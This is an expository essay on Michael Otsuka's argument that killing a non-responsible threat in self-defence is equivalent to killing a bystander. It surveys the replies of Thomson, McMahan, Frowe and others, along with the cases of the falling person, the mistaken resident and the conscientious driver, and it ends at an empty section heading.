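# Otsuka on Killing the Innocent in Self-Defence, and Whether Careful Agents Who Impose Risk Are Liable to Be Killed

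## Liability, blame and the cases philosophers argue from

The ethics of self-defence concerns when and why one person may injure or kill another to stop a threat. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists accepts that a victim may kill an attacker who is trying to murder him, if nothing less will save him. People disagree about whether the victim, or someone who comes to his aid, may also kill a person who threatens his life without having done anything blameworthy, such as a driver whose well-kept car goes out of control or a man blown off a roof by the wind.

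In *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, Michael Otsuka (1994) argued that it is wrong to kill a person who poses a threat if she is not morally responsible for it, because she has the same protection as a bystander. If she is responsible, he argued that she may be killed, even if she is blameless. He defended both claims again in 2016. Other philosophers have argued that the protection should extend to people who imposed a small risk with every proper precaution and then had bad luck. Their argument borrows from Otsuka's, but he does not make it.

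Philosophers in this literature use strange examples to work out which features of an attack make it permissible to kill the attacker. In *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, Jeff McMahan (1994) listed ten features of the standard case of justified killing, including that the attacker poses a lethal threat by what he is doing now, intends it, and has neither justification nor excuse, while the victim did not provoke him and has no less harmful way to survive. An ordinary murder attempt has all ten features, so philosophers remove some and see whether the killing is still permissible. Removing the attacker's malice and then his action leads to cases in which someone is a threat only because he is falling down a well.

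### Liability, desert and the lesser evil

A person is *liable* to a harm when she lacks a right against it in the circumstances, so that inflicting it does not wrong her. A murderous attacker, for example, is liable to be shot by his victim. If she shoots him, he has no complaint, nobody owes him compensation, and he may not shoot back. Writers disagree about why he lacks a right against being shot. Many say that he forfeited it by attacking. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), think the right never covered such circumstances.

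Liability differs from desert. McMahan (2005) argues in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that if someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill her even when everyone could live, but that her being liable gives no such reason. Liability determines only who should bear a harm that somebody has to bear. If an attacker's gun jams permanently and he can do no more damage, his liability gives nobody a reason to shoot him. Whether blameless people can be liable is a serious question, since calling the careful driver liable does not imply that she is wicked or deserves to die.

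In a *lesser-evil justification*, the person keeps her right, but someone is justified in infringing it because doing so prevents a much greater harm. In the stock example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an onlooker can turn it on to a side track where it will kill one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, so a small net gain would not justify turning the trolley, and many people think that someone owes compensation for his death. Some philosophers add, more controversially, that he may use force to resist.

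Most cases in the debate set one life against another. Killing one person to save one other prevents no greater harm, so a lesser-evil justification is normally unavailable. If the victim may still kill a blameless person who threatens him, the obvious explanation is that she is liable to be killed. Anyone who rejects that explanation must find another or accept that the victim may not kill her.

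Merely threatening someone does not make a person liable. When a police officer shoots at a murderer to prevent his next murder, the officer threatens the murderer's life, but McMahan concluded in 1994 that the murderer must not fight back. The murderer is liable to be shot, so the officer does not pose an *unjust threat*, which is a threat of harm to someone who is not liable to that harm. All the disputed cases involve unjust threats, because the victim in each has done nothing to lose his right to life.

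### Responsibility, blame and what the agent could know

Under Otsuka's 2016 test, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is *morally responsible* for a threat if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that they are dangerous. For McMahan, she need not be aware of the danger if she could have foreseen it. A person can be responsible in either sense without being *culpable*, which requires that she be blameworthy for the threat through malice, recklessness or negligence.

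Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, places responsibility and culpability on a single scale. An agent bears some responsibility for a wrongful harm when her conduct shows that she was willing to pursue her own ends at a real risk of violating other people's rights. She is culpable when she was willing to do so even though her evidence gave her moral reason not to impose that risk. The *minimally responsible agent*, whom most of the argument after Otsuka concerns, is at the bottom of the scale. She poses an unjust threat through a choice that was permissible on her evidence but that she could know carried some risk.

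The phrase "permissible on her evidence" relies on a distinction that Bazargan takes from Derek Parfit. An act is *permissible on the evidence* if it would be right if the world were as the agent's evidence indicates. It is *permissible given the facts* if it would be right in light of everything relevant, whether or not anyone could have known it. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, gives an example of an act that is permissible only in the second sense. Alfred wants his wife dead and buys what he takes to be poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Given the facts, he may hand it to her, though he is gravely at fault for his reason for doing so. Thomson uses the example to argue that fault does not determine what a person may do.

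Blameless threats involve the opposite mismatch. A careful driver has no reason to think that her car will fail today, so driving is permissible on her evidence. It is impermissible given the facts, because the car will fail and kill someone. Some people are reluctant to call her decision wrong in any sense. Bazargan allows that one might instead call it merely unfortunate, like a tornado or a disease, and describe the problem in terms of bad consequences. The question matters because McMahan holds that the driver is liable to defensive killing partly because her driving on this occasion lacks a justification in the facts.

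Thomson stresses that she is asking what a victim is *permitted* to do, not what we would *excuse*. A terrified person who kills a bystander to save himself may have a very good excuse, but he still ought not to have done it.

### Necessity and proportionality

Defensive force against a liable person must still be *necessary*. Thomson points out that if you can stop a murderous truck driver by waving your anti-tank gun and shouting, you may not blow up the truck.

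Defensive force also has to be proportionate, and McMahan divides this requirement according to who suffers the harm. *Narrow proportionality* limits what a defender may do to a liable person. Suppose Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can prevent the slap only by killing Angela with a flamethrower. Angela is liable to some force, but far less than that. *Wide proportionality* limits harm to people who are not liable. If Victor can repel Andy's attack only with a grenade that will also injure Billy, a bystander, the injury to Billy needs a lesser-evil justification, and the good Victor achieves must be much greater than the harm to Billy. Because Andy is liable, Victor may do more to him than he was going to do to Victor. Philosophers disagree about whether a blameless attacker is liable to less than a malicious one.

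### Five cases and three accounts

In each of these cases the victim has no other way to survive.

- *The culpable attacker.* A man who has long hated you chases you across a meadow in a truck, turning whenever you turn. You can blow up the truck with him inside it.
- *The falling person.* The wind blows someone down a well, and you are stuck at the bottom. She will crush you and live, because you will break her fall, unless you vaporise her with a ray gun. Robert Nozick invented the case in 1974.
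- *The mistaken resident.* A murderer has escaped from prison. His identical twin, who knows nothing about it, has a breakdown at night and knocks at the nearest house to ask for help. The resident reasonably takes him for the murderer and attacks, and he can live only by killing her.
- *The conscientious driver.* A woman maintains her car well and drives it alertly. A freak failure sends it towards a pedestrian, who can save himself by blowing it up, which will kill her.
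- *The rigged mobile phone.* A villain has secretly altered a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb next to you. The man has no reason to suspect anything. You cannot warn him, but you can shoot him.

Philosophers defend three competing accounts of liability in these cases. On Thomson's *causal account*, a person is liable if she will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, which she can do without fault and even without acting. On the *responsibility account*, which Otsuka and McMahan developed, she is liable only if she is morally responsible for an unjust threat, though she need not be culpable. On the *culpability account*, which Kimberly Ferzan defends, she is liable only if she is blameworthy.

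Thomson reaches her view by removing features from a case. She begins with the hateful truck driver, replaces him with a driver whom a villain has drugged into temporary madness, and then with a fat man whom a villain has pushed off a cliff towards you. She thinks you may kill the other person to save yourself in all three cases. If so, neither the first driver's fault nor his aggression can explain why you may kill him. In all three cases, the other person will kill you unless you kill him, and you have a right that he not kill you. He would violate that right by killing you, so Thomson concludes that he lacks a right that you not kill him.

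Thomson's argument depends most on the step about the fat man, since he does nothing except fall. She knows that some readers will reject this step, and she has a shrewd reply. Readers who think that only an agent can violate a right should also think that killing the fat man is at best excusable, and if they do, they confirm her claim that the permission to kill depends on the violation of a right. Otsuka can accept that claim, but he disputes that a falling body violates any right.

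| Case | Causal account | Responsibility account | Culpability account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpable attacker | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Falling person | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Mistaken resident | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Conscientious driver | Liable | Liable (McMahan) | Not liable |
| Rigged mobile phone | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |

Thomson's article does not discuss the driver or the man with the phone, but her reasoning covers both, because each is about to kill you and has no right to. McMahan distinguishes them by the kind of thing they are doing. People know that driving puts others at some risk, however small, but nobody thinks pressing a button on a phone does. The man with the phone therefore could not have foreseen the danger, and on McMahan's view he is no more responsible for it than the falling person.

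The driver's row in the table is the least certain. McMahan concedes that most of us have only weak or doubtful intuitions about her, and he treats her as a case where we need a theory to guide us, not as a test of the theory. The table also covers only liability. Some philosophers deny that the driver is liable but still allow the pedestrian to kill her, arguing that he may give his own life extra weight.

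### What "innocent" means

The word "innocent" causes confusion here. According to Smith's (2023) summary in *Refuting Otsuka's Moral Equivalence Thesis*, Otsuka's article uses "innocent threat" for someone whose mere presence endangers your life and who is not morally responsible for being there. An "innocent aggressor" intends to harm you but is not responsible for that intention. Bertram (2003), in *Libertarianism without inequality (4)*, gives the examples of a person under mind control and a person whose drink was spiked with a powerful drug. For Otsuka, a "bystander" neither endangers you nor is responsible for whatever does.

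McMahan's 2005 article uses "innocent threat" for almost the opposite class: agents like the resident and the driver, who pose an unjust threat through their own voluntary action and are responsible for it but not culpable. He calls the falling man a "nonresponsible threat". In 1994 he had used "innocent threat" for people who endanger others without acting at all. Bazargan uses "innocent threatener" for someone like a person whom a tornado hurls at you, and "non-responsible threatener" for the man with the phone. McMahan slips in a note that equates Thomson's "innocent aggressor" with his own innocent threat, since Thomson's aggressor is out of his mind on a villain's drug and would fail the first condition of Otsuka's test of responsibility.

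Otsuka confined his argument to people who lack responsibility, as McMahan (2018) notes in *Nonresponsible Killers*. Otsuka does not argue that killing the conscientious driver is wrong because the driver is blameless, though a reader who took "innocent" in his title in McMahan's 2005 sense would suppose so. McMahan argued in 1994 that killing a blameless person is normally wrong even when that person is responsible for the threat, but he has since given up that claim.

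In what follows, a *non-responsible threat* is anyone who threatens a life without being morally responsible for doing so. The term covers the falling person, the man with the rigged phone and both of Otsuka's "innocent" types. The resident and the driver are minimally responsible agents.

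## Otsuka's argument that a non-responsible threat is like a bystander

Otsuka published his argument about non-responsible threats in 1994 and revised it for the fourth chapter of *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003). He argues that you may not kill a bystander to save your own life, and that a person who falls towards you through no action of her own is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander is. He concludes that you may not kill her either, even though she will otherwise crush you. The claim that killing her is morally equivalent to killing a bystander is known as the *moral equivalence thesis*, and critics have mostly attacked this part of the argument. Otsuka also extends his conclusion to people who attack while drugged or deluded.

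### From the bystander to the falling person

Bertram reports that Otsuka's standard example of killing a bystander is grabbing someone and using him as a shield against a missile. If you instead duck and the missile hits the man behind you, you have allowed him to come to harm, which Otsuka thinks is much easier to justify than killing him. The prohibition on killing bystanders therefore depends on a firm distinction between killing and letting die. The prohibition also concerns cases in which only one life is at stake, so killing the bystander normally cannot be justified as the lesser evil. McMahan allows that there may be an exception if the bystander would unavoidably die soon anyway.

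Hardly anyone disputes this much. To get from the bystander to the falling person, Otsuka uses three cases, which Smith sets out:

- *The bystander near the track.* A runaway trolley will kill you unless you throw a bomb at it. The explosion will also kill someone standing nearby.
- *The passenger.* The same trolley is coming, but the innocent person is inside it.
- *The falling person.* This is the case of the well again, except that someone has pushed her off a tall building.

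Otsuka thinks if it is wrong to throw the bomb when the person is near the track, it is also wrong when she is inside the trolley, because her location makes no moral difference. He then argues that the passenger and the falling person differ only in whether a trolley or a human body will hit you. The falling person does not intend to hit you, and she has no more control over her body's path than the passenger has over the trolley's.

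The last step is the hardest to accept, but Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, retells the argument so that the step is smaller. In the first version, a piano is falling towards you from a building, and you can vaporise it only by also vaporising Paul, who is standing at a window. In the second, Paul is on top of the piano, through no doing of his own. In the third, there is no piano, and Paul's own weight will crush you. Anyone who thinks that you may vaporise him only in the third version has to explain why he loses his right not to be killed once the piano is gone.

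Thomson's explanation is that Paul himself will now kill you and has no right to do so. Otsuka and several others objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that a falling stone has no right to kill you either, yet it is absurd to say that a stone violates your rights. Thomson's defenders can reply that only moral agents have duties, and that an agent can fail in a duty without exercising any agency. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch and forgets. This example supports Thomson less than it seems to, because a person who makes a promise can usually write it down, whereas the falling person had no comparable chance to avoid falling on you.

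Thomson's view also has trouble with people who get in the way. She agrees that you may not kill someone who innocently blocks your escape from a fire. But someone who blocks it maliciously plays the same causal role, and he is plausibly liable to defensive force. If violating a right requires no agency, it is hard to see how she can treat the two differently.

A case from McMahan's 1994 article gives a further reason to doubt that causal position matters much. A shaft has collapsed on two miners, leaving too little oxygen for both to survive until the rescuers come. One of them caused the collapse in order to kill the other, and he has a small oxygen tank. The innocent miner may take the tank by force, even though the culprit is no longer attacking anyone and taking it will kill him. So a person can be liable to be killed when he is not a present threat, just as the police officer who shoots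 at a murderer is a threat without being liable. The two cases do not settle what you may do to the falling person, since McMahan thought at the time that the right of self-defence probably had several independent foundations, and being a threat might be enough in some cases. But defenders of Thomson's view still have to explain why it would be enough in the case of the falling person.

Bertram complains that reasoning by small steps like this feels slightly like a sorites, the ancient puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time. The comparison would damage Otsuka's argument if each step removed a little of the bystander's protection. But Otsuka claims that this protection depends on responsibility, and the innocent person has no responsibility in any of the cases, so the steps don't gradually reduce it. Something other than responsibility may change along the way, and the better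 objections to Otsuka are attempts to identify it.

### Why he needs killings that are side effects

You use someone's body to save yourself when you hold him up as a shield against a missile, but you do not use the falling person for anything when you vaporise her. If Otsuka had relied on human shields alone, an opponent could have agreed that killing them is wrong, but only because you use them. That explanation would imply nothing about the falling person.

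That reply fails for the bystander near the track, because her death does nothing to save you, and you would be glad if she got clear of the explosion. You kill her only as a side effect of destroying the trolley. But you intend to kill the falling person, because vaporising her is how you survive. Many philosophers think that it is harder to justify killing someone as an intended means than as a side effect. So if it is wrong to kill even the bystander near the track, killing the falling person should be at least as hard to justify. In his 1994 article, McMahan compared innocent attackers only with bystanders killed as a means, and he later called Otsuka's argument superior partly because it included side effects.

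Otsuka went further than he needed to when he compared killing the falling person with killing a bystander to eat her, or to replace your failing organs with hers. McMahan thinks he overreached, because the cannibal and the organ thief use their victims, while you don't use the falling person when you kill her.

Side-effect cases have their own weakness, because people are less sure about them. As Smith explains, McMahan pointed out in his 2002 book *The Ethics of Killing* that someone who thinks you may kill the falling person can easily say that you may also throw the bomb. Almost nobody will say that you may eat a stranger. Otsuka therefore needed a killing that people firmly believe is wrong but that does not involve using anyone. He and McMahan took some time to settle on one.

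### Attackers who are drugged or deluded

Unlike a falling person, who does nothing, an innocent aggressor, such as the person with the spiked drink, decides to kill you and comes after you with a knife. Otsuka argues that you may not kill this attacker either, because she is no more responsible for her intention than the falling person is for her fall. The argument also covers people who attack during a temporary delusion or bout of mental illness.

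McMahan defended a similar step in 1994 with two cases. In one, a gust of wind sweeps a man off the roof he is repairing. In the other, a hypnotist with irresistible power over a man orders him to throw himself off a roof at a passer-by. Each man will kill the woman below unless she deflects him with her pitchfork, which will kill him. McMahan could find no relevant difference between the two men, since forces beyond their control hurl both at her. However, the hypnosis case makes the step look easier than it is. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman held that moving under hypnosis is not something a person does, and if he is right, the hypnotised man is no more acting than the man blown off the roof. The drugged attacker with the knife is a better test, because she has a plan and acts on it.

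Otsuka's extension works only if an intention has no moral significance when the person is not responsible for having it. McMahan says explicitly in 2018 that such an intention has no more moral significance than the movements of the person's body. This is consistent with what both philosophers say about the falling person, but it conflicts with a common feeling that someone who is trying to kill you has made herself a fair target in a way that someone who merely falls has not. That feeling is reliable in ordinary attacks, where the attacker is responsible for what she is trying to do, but it probably tells us nothing about an attacker whose intention was caused by a spiked drink.

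Otsuka makes an exception for people who have permanently lost the capacity for moral agency. On Bertram's account of the chapter, you may kill them in self-defence because they now have a lower moral status and saving your life at their expense does not make impermissible use of them. The drugged attacker keeps her full status because the drug will wear off. The awkward result is that two people could attack you in the same way, neither of them responsible, and you could kill only the one who will never recover. The exception also has nothing to do with liability as Otsuka explains it elsewhere. A person who permanently loses her agency would have the lower status whether or not she attacked anyone, so it is unclear why that status would let you kill her as an attacker but not as a bystander.

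### Running the argument in reverse

Otsuka anticipated an objection to his method. He uses the conviction that you may not kill a bystander to argue against the conviction that you may kill a threat. Someone who accepts the moral equivalence thesis could instead start from the conviction that you may kill the falling person and conclude that you may kill the bystander too.

Few people will want to go that way, since they would have to accept that they may kill uninvolved strangers to save themselves. Most of those who are sure that you may kill the falling person will prefer to reject the equivalence. The objection still raises the question of why one conviction should give way to the other. Bertram worries that Otsuka privileges some intuitions without justification, and he thinks the problem is most acute for attackers, not for falling people. He gives the examples of a child trained from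 birth as an assassin and someone who has heard nothing but anti-Semitic propaganda all his life. When such a person comes after his victims with a gun, Otsuka's view seems to forbid them to kill him. Bertram thinks that many people will find this crazy, and that their conviction about the child is no less secure than their conviction about bystanders.

Otsuka replied in the comments under Bertram's post on the same day. He conceded that a general policy of never killing trained child assassins might have unacceptably bad consequences, as might a policy of never killing innocent human shields. Setting those consequences aside, and assuming that the child could still grow into a decent person, he thought it far from crazy to say that the target may not kill the child. Suppose that a fully responsible adult is about to shoot someone, and that the only way to stop him is to kill his innocent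 child. Everyone would agree that killing the child is wrong. Otsuka challenged readers to name a morally significant difference between that child and the child assassin.

The remark about costs follows a footnote about war in Otsuka's book. He writes there that in an atmosphere of emergency and catastrophe, ordinary constraints on killing "begin to lose their grip". He argues that people would be defenceless if they could not fight enemy leaders who work through innocent aggressors and hide behind innocent shields, and that this is too much to accept for the sake of observing the constraint. John McGeady, another commenter, called this a cop-out. He wrote that two people who call themselves a nation may apparently kill innocent aggressors whom neither may kill alone.

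McGeady's example misses the point of the footnote, which concerns the scale of the disaster. Two people who give themselves a group name do not thereby face a catastrophe. The allowance is close to a lesser-evil justification, and most philosophers who believe in strong rights accept something like it. A better objection would be that the footnote does not say how bad things must be before the allowance applies. In an example of McMahan's, a soldier fighting in a just war faces a boy of about twelve whom the enemy has abducted, brutalised, lied to and drugged, and one of them will die. According to common opinion and the traditional theory of the just war, the soldier may shoot. On Otsuka's view, whether he may shoot seems to depend on what would happen if soldiers generally held their fire, and it is strange for one boy's right to life to depend on that.

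McMahan shares the intuition that you may kill a non-responsible threat, but he tries to explain it away. He thinks people unconsciously confuse what you may do with what others would excuse you for doing, and that they generalise too readily from the far more common cases in which the attacker is culpable. Both explanations are plausible, but a critic can explain away the intuition that you may not kill a bystander in the same way. Perhaps our certainty about that intuition comes from cases in which the killer uses the bystander, and we have extended it to cases in which he does not.

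### Using a person and removing a danger

Frowe (2008), in *Equating Innocent Threats and Bystanders*, argued that Otsuka confuses killing someone as a means with treating the person herself as a means. The cannibal who kills a stranger for food is glad that she is there, but he doesn't need her to die, since he would be just as well fed if he could eat her arm and leave her alive. By contrast, you need the falling person gone, but you want nothing from her and would much prefer that she had never come near you.

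The philosopher Warren Quinn had already suggested in 1989 that it is harder to justify harming someone to profit from her presence than harming her to remove an obstacle she presents. Philosophers call the first *exploitative* harming and the second *eliminative* harming. Jonathan Quong, whose 2009 article Ross discusses, also argued that whether you may kill an innocent threat depends on a distinction of this kind.

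Otsuka anticipated an objection close to Frowe's. He argued that a person's relation to her body is so intimate that you cannot intend to destroy the body without intending to destroy her. This is a good answer to the claim that you vaporise only the falling body and that her death is a side effect. It does not answer Frowe, because you can intend someone's death without using her.

Otsuka's better reply is that you do not use the bystander near the track or the passenger either. Frowe disputes the description of these people as bystanders. She argues that a person tied to an oncoming trolley is a threat whom you may kill. In her later book *Defensive Killing* (2014), as McMahan reports, she defines a bystander as someone who does not endanger you and whose presence does not reduce what you may do to defend yourself, but whom you could harm in order to escape. The person near the track does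 not fit that definition, because her presence makes it wrong to throw the bomb. The literature calls someone in her position a *moral obstacle*, and Frowe counts moral obstacles as a kind of threat. She concludes that the moral equivalence thesis is false, since on her definitions you always use a bystander when you kill one but never use a falling person when you kill them.

McMahan had tried to describe a bystander whom you kill without using her. You are running from a murderer and must cross a narrow, wobbly public bridge on which a hiker is standing. You kill her to remove an obstacle if you shake the bridge to tip her off, and as a side effect if you run on to it knowing that she will fall. Thomson had described people in the hiker's position as bystanders, and so did McMahan, but Frowe says that the hiker cannot be one because she contributes to the danger. McMahan observes that ordinary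 usage is against Frowe, since people call children who live near a military target innocent bystanders when a bomb aimed at the target will kill them. Whether the hiker counts as a bystander does not decide whether it would be wrong to tip her off the bridge.

### McMahan's restatement with shields and obstructors

In 2018 McMahan responded by dropping the word "bystander". He adopts Frowe's distinction between a *direct* threat, who will kill you unless you prevent it, and an *indirect* threat, who endangers you but will not herself kill you, like the hiker. He then restates the argument. It is normally wrong to kill a non-responsible indirect threat to save one person, whether you kill her to remove her or as a side effect. Nothing about a non-responsible direct threat makes killing her easier to justify. So it is normally wrong to kill her too.

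To support this, he adapts cases from Amir Saemi and Philip Atkins. In every row of the table except the last, a murderer is about to kill a victim, and a woman who is in no way responsible is nearby.

| Case | What the victim does to survive | How the innocent woman dies |
|---|---|---|
| Shield behind | Shoots the murderer with a powerful gun, and the bullet goes on into the woman behind him | As a side effect, after the bullet has hit the murderer |
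| Shield in front | Shoots the murderer through the woman | As a side effect, before the bullet reaches the murderer |
| Obstructor | Has only a weak gun, so he shoots the woman out of the way and then shoots the murderer | As a means; he removes her |
| Literal shield | Has only a knife, so he kills the woman and shelters behind her body | As a means; he uses her |
| Falling person | Vaporises the woman who is falling on him | As a means; he removes her |

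McMahan sets aside the case of the literal shield. Killing her is worse than killing the falling person, so her case can't support any conclusion about killing the falling person. For the same reason, he now thinks Otsuka was mistaken to illustrate the argument with a case of using someone.

Otsuka's argument relies mainly on the obstructor case, in which an innocent woman is standing between the victim and the man he needs to shoot. It seems plainly wrong for the victim to shoot her in the head because she is in the way. Yet he would kill her as you would kill the falling person, intentionally and in order to remove her, without using her. Otsuka lacked a case like this in 1994, one in which our conviction is firm and the difference between using and removing someone cannot explain it.

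McMahan uses the shields to argue for a stronger claim. He admits it may not be obvious that the victim must not shoot when the woman is behind the murderer. But he thinks it is clearer that an impartial outsider may not kill her to save the victim, and clearer still when she is in front. The victim could be allowed more than the outsider only if people may give their own lives extra weight, and neither McMahan nor Frowe defends killing non-responsible threats on that ground. If it is wrong to kill the woman in front, whose death is only a side effect, it should be worse to kill the falling person, whose death is intended.

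Otsuka had reached a similar position in 2016. He accepted McMahan's criticism of his trolley cases and turned to a case from Thomson's article. A train is coming, and your only refuge is a tiny alcove that someone already occupies. You can squeeze in and crush him, or pull him out and take his place, so that the train kills him. Most people think both acts are wrong. McMahan sees no morally significant difference between killing the man in the alcove and shooting the obstructor.

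Quong's work suggests a way to resist this comparison. He holds that people have a claim to the space their bodies occupy, so crushing the man in the alcove takes space he has a claim to, whereas vaporising the falling person does not. Otsuka replies that someone who arrives second still has a legitimate claim to refuge. Smith sides with Quong, citing an English case about a bracelet found at Heathrow and a Roman rule about unowned property. Those rules settle who keeps lost or ownerless things, and it is hard to see how they bear on who may shelter from a train. An appeal to space also seems an odd explanation of why you may not crush the man, since the obvious objection is that he will die.

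McMahan's restatement therefore protects the argument from Frowe's objection about using people, but McMahan gives up Otsuka's comparison with cannibalism. The restatement also doesn't remove the undisputed difference that the falling person, unlike the obstructor, is going to kill you.

### Whether it matters that she will kill you herself

Frowe thinks this difference is decisive. Suppose the falling person could steer away from you but would break her leg doing so. Frances Kamm, whom Burri cites for the example, thinks the falling person would have to steer away, although an onlooker would not have to break his own leg to save you. Frowe agrees that we must make greater sacrifices to avoid killing people than to avoid endangering them in other ways. If the falling person cannot steer, you or someone else may impose on her the harm she would have had to accept.

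This does not yet permit you to kill her, because Frowe accepts that a person who threatens you unintentionally need not give up her life to spare yours. Frowe adds that the falling person has a duty to bear most of the harm of dying, and that you may inflict the rest as the lesser evil because it is much smaller than the harm of your death.

McMahan replies that there is no duty here for anyone to enforce. The falling person cannot steer, and nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. If she could steer and refused, she would be responsible for the threat and would no longer be the kind of person Otsuka is defending. I think—

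and the point is hard to escape—that this reply succeeds against the idea of a duty, though it looks less fair from the bottom of the well. Burri finds an insight in Thomson's view here. Your rights are supposed to give you the main say over what happens to your body. If they lapse because the falling person has no control, while hers remain in force against you, her bad luck becomes yours.

McMahan also doubts that people have a special duty to stop their own bodies from killing. Suppose that a villain will drop your unconscious body on an innocent person unless you pay him a lot. If you pay, he will drop a stranger's body on someone else instead. McMahan feels slightly inclined to say that you should pay, but he attributes this to squeamishness about being involved in a killing. If your body would do slightly less harm than the stranger's, he thinks that you ought not to pay. He also points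 out that Frowe's view would oblige an onlooker who could safely vaporise an unconscious falling person to do so, because she holds that people must act on lesser-evil justifications when they have them. Many people who would let the potential victim kill the falling person will not accept that an onlooker must.

Frowe also argues from things you may obviously do. You may step aside and let the falling person hit the ground. You may move under a shield, or stay under one that already covers you. If you happen to be holding a flagpole upright, you may go on holding it, even though she will land on it and die. Frowe takes the flagpole case from Otsuka's article, along with an account of killing on which you kill someone if you start or sustain a sequence of events that results in her death, or insert her into one. By that account you kill the falling person in all these cases, so Frowe sees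 no reason why you may not use the ray gun.

McMahan answers that in these cases you let her die rather than kill her, because you only decline to cushion her fall. If she had thrown herself down the well to crush you and had landed on your flagpole, we would say that she had killed herself by accident. This is convincing, but it means giving up Otsuka's account of killing, at least as Frowe applies it.

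McMahan's remaining cases vary in strength. In one, the falling person has already landed, and the victim will die of a ruined organ unless a surgeon kills the person who fell and transplants hers. McMahan thinks this is plainly wrong, and that it therefore cannot have been permissible to kill her a moment earlier, while she was still falling. But the surgeon would be using her body, so anyone who accepts Frowe's distinction can explain why killing her is wrong after she lands even if it was permissible before. McMahan has to say that the distinction makes no difference here, although he grants that it often does.

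Otsuka's other pair of cases is harder to dismiss. In the first, a villain puts a gun to your head and orders you to kill an unconscious woman. Most people think it would be wrong to obey, even if nobody could blame you. In the second, the villain puts you at the bottom of a well, throws you a ray gun and drops the same woman on you. Most people think you may shoot her. In both cases the villain alone is responsible, and you would be safe if the woman had never been there. The only difference McMahan can find is that the villain threatens you with a gun in one case and with the woman's body in the other. Frowe can insist that this is the difference she has in mind, but it is a difference in what the villain does, since the woman is unconscious in both cases.

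Burri thinks both sides are wrong to look for something that favours one of the two people in the well. Neither is to blame, and each can survive only if the other dies, so she argues that you should toss a coin and shoot only if you win. Otsuka and McMahan would answer that the two are not in the same position, because you would be killing someone and the other person would merely be falling. Tossing a coin is also inconsistent with the moral equivalence thesis, unless you would also toss one before throwing the bomb at the trolley.

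## Where Otsuka draws the line: blameless agents who are responsible

On Otsuka's view, the falling person keeps her right not to be killed because she is not responsible for her fall. He does not give the same protection to blameless people who are responsible for the threats they pose. The case of the mistaken resident shows his reason most clearly.

### The mistaken resident

The resident cannot tell the murderer's harmless twin from the murderer, so attacking the twin is permissible relative to her evidence but not relative to the facts. In McMahan's version she lunges at him with a knife, and in other versions she shoots.

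The twin has not attacked anyone or tried to pass for his brother. He has therefore done nothing to lose his right to life, and the resident poses an unjust threat to him. Her mistake about him may be entirely reasonable, but it is not something he did. If he were not allowed to defend himself, he would have to let her kill him because he looks like a brother who committed crimes.

This does not yet explain why the resident loses her own right to life, since the falling person also poses an unjust threat and Otsuka thinks the falling person keeps that right. His explanation is that the resident has rational control over something very dangerous. On page 91 of his 1994 article, in a sentence quoted in Bazargan's *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (2016), Otsuka argues that "it is not unfair" if a person who shoots at somebody who turns out to be innocent thereby loses her "moral immunity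 from being killed".

She gambles her own immunity on being right about her target. Otsuka later explained this idea using a distinction from Ronald Dworkin's work on equality. A person has bad *option luck* when she loses a gamble that she could have foreseen and declined, as an investor does when her shares collapse. She has bad *brute luck* when her misfortune did not result from any gamble of hers. The resident has bad option luck, and the person whom the wind blows down a well has bad brute luck. In *Moral luck* (2009), Otsuka applied the same distinction to blame. He argued that it need not be unfair for a person's blameworthiness to depend on luck if she chose to expose herself to that luck. The resident is not blameworthy, so that argument does not cover her directly, but it relies on the same view of fairness.

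The modest claim "not unfair" answers a complaint the resident might make, but it does not explain why she should die and not the twin. To explain that, Otsuka needs to compare the two, since she chose to endanger someone and he only knocked on a door. Later defenders of the responsibility account make this comparison explicit and argue that it is fairer for the person who took the risk to bear the loss. Burri doubts that responsibility alone can support that conclusion.

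Kimberly Ferzan objects that the resident would also have been gambling if she had held back, but with her own life. Morality does not require her to take that gamble, so Ferzan thinks we should not hold her liable for taking the other one. Bazargan replies that gambling with someone else's life is morally different from gambling with your own. By attacking, the resident moves a risk from herself to a man who may be innocent, for her own benefit. This is a good reason not to make the twin bear the loss. But Bazargan grants that the resident was at risk whatever she did, which makes her attack rather unlike an investor's purchase of shares.

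Like the attacker whose drink someone has spiked, the resident deliberately sets out to kill a person who has done nothing. But the drug has taken over the attacker's judgment, while the resident's mind is working properly and she is in control of the knife. She has merely drawn a false conclusion from good evidence.

### Awareness and foreseeability

Otsuka's test of responsibility requires a sound mind, control and a third condition that sources report differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it from page 52 of his 2016 chapter as awareness of danger. Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, cites the same page but says the agent must have been able to foresee that her action might lead to the kind of outcome it did.

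The resident meets the third condition in either form, because she knows what a knife does. The two versions give different results for someone who fails to notice a risk. Suppose a shopkeeper never reads the warning on a gas heater, runs it in a sealed room and is about to poison the tenant upstairs. He is unaware of the danger but could easily have discovered it. If responsibility requires awareness, he is not responsible, and the tenant is no more permitted to kill him than to kill a bystander. If it requires only foreseeability, he is responsible and may be liable to be killed.

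The awareness version strangely implies that the negligent shopkeeper would keep his right to life while the resident, who was not negligent, would lose hers. It also fits badly with the claim, which Burri attributes to defenders of the responsibility account, that we can blame a person for an outcome only if she is responsible for it. If the shopkeeper's ignorance removes his responsibility, nobody can blame him for the poisoning either. One could reply that he is responsible for his earlier failure to read the label, but that reply relies on foreseeability at the earlier point. The encyclopedia quotes Otsuka's own words, so awareness is the safer reading of what he wrote. Foreseeability is the better condition for the account to adopt, and McMahan adopts it.

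It also makes more people liable. A driver who has never given a thought to the dangers of driving could still have foreseen them.

### McMahan's argument about the driver

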